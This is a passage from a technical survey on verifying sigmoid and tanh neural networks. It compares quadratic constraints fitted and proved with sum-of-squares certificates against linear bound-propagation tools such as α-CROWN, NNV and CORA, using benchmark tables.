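On the sigmoid network, constant multipliers gave tighter output sets than both competitors. On the tanh network, Newton and Papachristodoulou also report tighter sets than existing methods. They show accuracy by plotting the output sets for one network of each kind, so there is no average improvement. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the two sectors from that of the optimisation method.

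Two sectors double the number of activation inequalities but, unlike links between layers, keep the sparse structure that speeds up the solver. This helps in very deep networks. With 100 layers, α,β-CROWN needed over 1,000 seconds for sigmoid and tanh even with one neuron per layer. The sparse method was also considerably faster than the version that ignores the structure. Most networks in use are far shallower and wider than these.

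### Constraints with curved edges

The weighted sum of the two sectors has a curved boundary, a hyperbola, although each sector has straight edges. One can also look for curved constraints from the start. A general quadratic constraint on one neuron has six coefficients:

q(x, y) = c₁x² + c₂y² + c₃xy + c₄x + c₅y + c₆ ≥ 0.

A simple example for tanh is

xy + y − x ≥ 0 for every real x.

The function y = tanh(x) satisfies (1 + x)y − x ≥ 0 for every real x. For x ≥ 0, the inequality is equivalent to y ≥ x/(1 + x), which holds because e²ˣ ≥ 1 + 2x and so tanh(x) = 1 − 2/(e²ˣ + 1) ≥ 1 − 1/(1 + x). For −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, y ≥ x gives (1 + x)y ≥ x + x², so the left side is at least x². For x < −1, both (1 + x)y and −x are positive.

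For positive x, the boundary of the constraint is exactly the softsign curve, which lies below tanh and levels off as tanh does. The constraint therefore forces the output to be at least 0.909 at x = 10 and 0.990 at x = 100, without assuming an input range.

### Fitting the constraints by computer

Finding such inequalities by hand is slow, and a good set depends on the input range. Khalife and colleagues automate the search in two stages. A program first fits candidate quadratics to sample points, and a separate check then proves that each candidate holds on the whole curve.

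The fitting stage uses three kinds of points: points on a short stretch of the curve where the constraint should be tight, points spread over the whole curve, and points off the curve that the constraint should exclude. The program chooses the six coefficients so that q is at least a small margin γ at the points on the curve and at most −γ at the points off it. It allows violations but penalizes each one, and it adds a smaller penalty on the size of the coefficients. This is a convex quadratic program, so a solver reliably finds the best answer. It has the same form as a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of data.

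For tanh on [−20, 20], Khalife and colleagues used 5,000 points over the whole curve and a margin of 0.01. They fitted candidates on four overlapping stretches of the left half:

| Stretch | Side of the curve that the candidate bounds |
|---|---|
| −4 to −1.5 | above |
| −2 to 0 | above |
| −2 to −0.7 | below |
| −1.2 to −0.5 | below |

Because tanh is odd, replacing (x, y) with (−x, −y) turns each candidate into one for the right half. This gives eight constraints, and the output range constraint 1 − y² ≥ 0 is the ninth.

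### Proving the fitted constraints

A candidate that is positive at every sample could still be negative between two of them. The second stage therefore looks for a sum-of-squares certificate. If g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₖ ≥ 0 describe a region, the certificate writes

q = σ₁g₁ + … + σₖgₖ + σ₀,

where every σ is a polynomial that is a sum of squares. All terms on the right are non-negative in the region, so q is too. This is the S-procedure with polynomial multipliers, and a semidefinite program can search for it.

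The method needs a region described by polynomials, which tanh doesn't have. Khalife and colleagues replace the curve by a thin band around a polynomial p:

−ε ≤ y − p(x) ≤ ε,

where ε is a proven bound on the error |tanh(x) − p(x)|. The band contains the curve, so a constraint that holds on the band holds for tanh.

One polynomial can't follow tanh closely over [−20, 20], so the interval is split at 0, ±1, ±2.5, ±4 and ±6. Each of the eight inner pieces uses a degree-7 polynomial that equals tanh at selected points, with an error bound that also covers the rounding of its coefficients. On the two tails, from 6 to 20 and from −20 to −6, a constant is enough, since tanh(6) is within 0.000013 of 1. Each candidate must pass the check on all ten pieces.

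The margin in the fitting stage matters because the band extends slightly beyond the curve, so a constraint whose boundary crosses or touches the curve generally fails. The two-sector constraints have this problem. A computer can store tanh(1) only approximately, which puts the centre slightly off the curve and makes the inequality false there by a tiny amount. Adding a small positive constant fixes this.

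Khalife and colleagues also verified the constraints with two automatic theorem provers, Z3 and Alt-Ergo, inside a tool for checking program code.

For the hard saturation of an actuator, the same procedure gave four fitted constraints on [−5, 5], plus the output range. Khalife and colleagues used these constraints to find an ellipsoid that the state of a car's active suspension never leaves when the actuator's force is limited to 100 N. This ellipsoid lies inside the one from a locally tightened sector bound. Based on the objective values they report, its volume in the space of the suspension's states is about 11 times smaller.

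### The benchmark on random tanh networks

Khalife and colleagues then compared the nine constraints with the generic pair (the sector [0, 1] and the output range) and with three tools. NNV and CORA pass sets of possible values through the layers, representing them as shapes called star sets and zonotopes. α-CROWN encloses each activation between two straight lines and adjusts their slopes to tighten the final bound.

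The 27 architectures combined 10, 20 or 40 inputs with two, four or six layers and 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. There were 100 networks per architecture, each with random weights, two outputs and inputs between −1 and 1. Interval bound propagation confirmed that every neuron's input stayed within [−20, 20], where the fitted constraints are valid.

The table shows how much wider each method's output intervals were, on average, than those from the nine constraints. A negative number means the method's intervals were narrower.

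| Inputs | Layers | Neurons per layer | Generic pair | NNV | α-CROWN | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | +72.4% | +35.7% | −1.5% | +15.8% |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | +94.7% | +57.2% | −24.5% | +10.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | +87.7% | +68.8% | +2.0% | +25.1% |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | +87.7% | +82.8% | +10.1% | +22.4% |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | +38.7% | +35.5% | +2.6% | +15.7% |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | +93.3% | +61.4% | −13.8% | +10.0% |
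| 40 | 2 | 64 | +73.0% | +65.4% | +18.7% | +22.7% |
| 40 | 6 | 64 | +84.4% | +87.6% | +24.8% | +29.1% |

Across the 27 architectures, the generic pair gave widths 38.7 to 94.8 percent larger than the fitted quadratics did. The difference comes entirely from the constraints, since the semidefinite program was otherwise the same.

NNV's intervals were 35.5 to 103.8 percent wider than those from the eight fitted quadratics, and CORA's were 10.0 to 36.4 percent wider. α-CROWN was the closest competitor. With 16 neurons per layer, its intervals were 7.9 percent narrower on average, and the advantage was largest at six layers. With 64 neurons per layer, they were wider in every case, by up to 26.6 percent. Khalife and colleagues relate this to an earlier finding that linear bounds lose precision in wider networks. α-CROWN may do well in narrow networks because it fits its lines to each neuron's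 input range, while the eight fitted quadratics are the same for every neuron.

All these percentages compare one method with another, not with the true output range, so they don't measure how much slack remains in the tightest method.

The improvement is expensive. The largest networks have 384 neurons, so nine constraints per neuron need 3,456 multipliers, while the generic pair needs 768. Average times for the networks with 40 inputs were:

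| Layers and neurons per layer | Nine constraints | Generic pair | NNV | α-CROWN | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 16 | 1.65 s | 0.43 s | 0.34 s | 3.80 s | 0.012 s |
| 6 layers of 16 | 6.29 s | 0.84 s | 1.55 s | 22.44 s | 0.028 s |
| 2 layers of 64 | 17.67 s | 2.55 s | 1.79 s | 3.29 s | 0.040 s |
| 6 layers of 64 | 378.0 s | 17.6 s | 22.3 s | 21.7 s | 0.123 s |

At the largest size, the fitted constraints took 21 times as long as the generic pair and about 3,000 times as long as CORA, whose intervals were 29 percent wider. α-CROWN ran on a cloud GPU and the others on a desktop computer, so its times are not directly comparable.

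### Random networks and trained ones

Random networks are useful for comparing constraints because averaging over 100 of them reduces the effect of any single network. They are weaker evidence about the improvement on a trained network, which depends on the neurons' input ranges. Curved constraints help most when these ranges include the bends of tanh. If all inputs stay close to zero, tanh is almost a straight line and even a simple local sector is accurate, and if all neurons are deeply saturated, local output ranges are nearly exact.

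In a random network, this depends largely on the scale of the weights. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024) note in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* that normally distributed weights tend to leave sigmoid neurons always on or always off, so they adjusted the weights in their tests. Training can affect verification just as strongly, as it did for the interval bounds of Mao and colleagues' image classifiers.

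Khalife and colleagues tested one trained tanh network, a flight controller for a fixed-wing aircraft. The network has 27 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and four outputs, and they bounded the outputs in 360 directions. On average, the fitted constraints gave bounds 6.4 percent tighter than NNV's and 1.2 percent tighter than α-CROWN's. The advantage over NNV was clearly much smaller than for random networks with two layers of 64 neurons, where NNV's intervals were 65 to 69 percent wider than those from the fitted constraints, although the first measure averages bounds over many directions and the second averages interval widths. Computing the bounds with the fitted constraints took 28.5 seconds, compared with 18.6 for NNV, 3.6 for α-CROWN and 0.19 for CORA.

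One trained network can't show what is typical either. For a larger trained network, the computed input ranges may exceed [−20, 20], in which case the constraints would have to be fitted and proved again on a wider interval.

### Enclosing the curve between straight lines

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* calls the pair of lines that methods such as α-CROWN place around each neuron's curve a single-neuron relaxation. To bound an output from below, such a method starts at the last layer and replaces each neuron's output with the lower line if the output's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting linear function is trivial to minimise over a box of inputs, so the method needs no semidefinite program.

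The result depends on the choice of lines, and the lines closest to the curve aren't always best. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small sigmoid network. Two neurons with outputs y₁ and y₂ receive u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are between −1 and 1, so each neuron's input lies in [−2, 2]. The goal is to prove that 7y₂ − y₁ is positive. Its true minimum is about 0.334, at u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 1.

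| Lines used for both neurons | Slope | Proven lower bound on 7y₂ − y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest area between the lines | 0.204 | −0.079 |
| Tangents at the ends of the range | 0.104 | 0.177 |

The property can be proved with the tangents but not with the closer lines, even though the tangents leave a much larger area between them. The worst case occurs when the second neuron's input is −2, where the lower tangent is exact. The closer line gives 0.064 there instead of 0.119, and the factor 7 magnifies the error.

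The best choice here uses the tangent at −2 for the second neuron and the closer upper line for the first, which gives a lower bound of about 0.307. Methods with tunable lines find such combinations automatically.

Chevalier and colleagues derived the formula this requires for the sigmoid. The slope of the curve at x is 1/(2cosh(x) + 2), so a line with slope s touches it where

x = ±arcosh(1/(2s) − 1),

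with the plus sign for upper lines and the minus sign for lower ones. The line's height at zero is then sigmoid(x) − sx. Each neuron has one free number, s, within limits set by its input range. The program improves all the slopes together by gradient steps, and it can stop at any time with a valid bound. In a given input range, these lines can trace the smallest convex region that contains the curve, so no other convex enclosure of a single neuron is tighter.

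Chevalier and colleagues tested the method, α-sig, against α-CROWN on random sigmoid networks with four layers. With five neurons per layer, α-sig took 0.10 seconds and α-CROWN took 37.4. With 1,000 neurons per layer, they took 9.98 and 82.9 seconds. In networks with 50 or more neurons per layer and weights of a fixed scale, α-sig's bounds were only 0.09 to 1.3 percent tighter. With five or ten neurons per layer, they ranged from 33 percent looser to 28 percent tighter. Chevalier and colleagues attribute the looser bounds to their input ranges, which they computed with plain interval bound propagation, while α-CROWN computes better ones.

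The input range matters even more to linear methods than to quadratic ones. If a neuron's input can be any real number, the only lines that stay on one side of the sigmoid are horizontal, so α-sig only bounds the output between 0 and 1. Quadratic constraints, such as sectors and xy + y − x ≥ 0, still relate the output to the input.

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a separate formula for each activation. Its method, SLiR, chooses the slope of a line and then shifts the line until it provably lies on one side of the curve. This requires only a Lipschitz constant or the function's critical points. SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best earlier methods.

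Several linear bounds would follow the activation's curve more closely than one, as several quadratic constraints do. Linear methods rarely use several because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the number of constraints grows exponentially as the bounds pass from layer to layer. In a semidefinite program, each extra quadratic constraint adds only one multiplier per neuron, although the program is already slow to solve.

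### The price of treating neurons separately

Even the best lines describe each neuron separately. For the earlier example of two tanh neurons that receive u and u + 0.1, with u between −1 and 1, the best lines give an upper bound of 0.191 on y₂ − y₁, whereas the constraint that links the two neurons gave 0.1. No convex enclosure of the separate neurons can give a bound below 0.191, because the smallest such enclosure already allows that value.

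The loss can also come from the shape of the input set. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) considers inputs in a ball, where the sum of the squared changes is limited. Ordinary bound propagation replaces the ball with the surrounding box, where all inputs can reach their extremes at once. For inputs in a ball of radius 1 centred at zero, the maximum sum of two ReLU outputs is √2, but the box gives a bound of 2. *SDP-CROWN* uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds that account for the ball. For ReLU neurons with n inputs in a ball centred at zero, these bounds can be tighter by a factor of up to √n.

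Khalife and colleagues measured how links between neurons affect output bounds for trained ReLU networks used in aircraft collision avoidance. With exact constraints on each neuron but no links, their output intervals were about half as wide as α-CROWN's. Linking neurons in blocks of up to ten narrowed the intervals by another 28 to 30 percent but raised the solver time per bound from 8.3 to 239 seconds. Tanh has no exact quadratic description, so these gains may not carry over to it.

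The two approaches can also be combined. Khalife and colleagues found that α-CROWN's output intervals on the collision-avoidance networks were about 33 percent narrower when it used neuron ranges from the semidefinite method.
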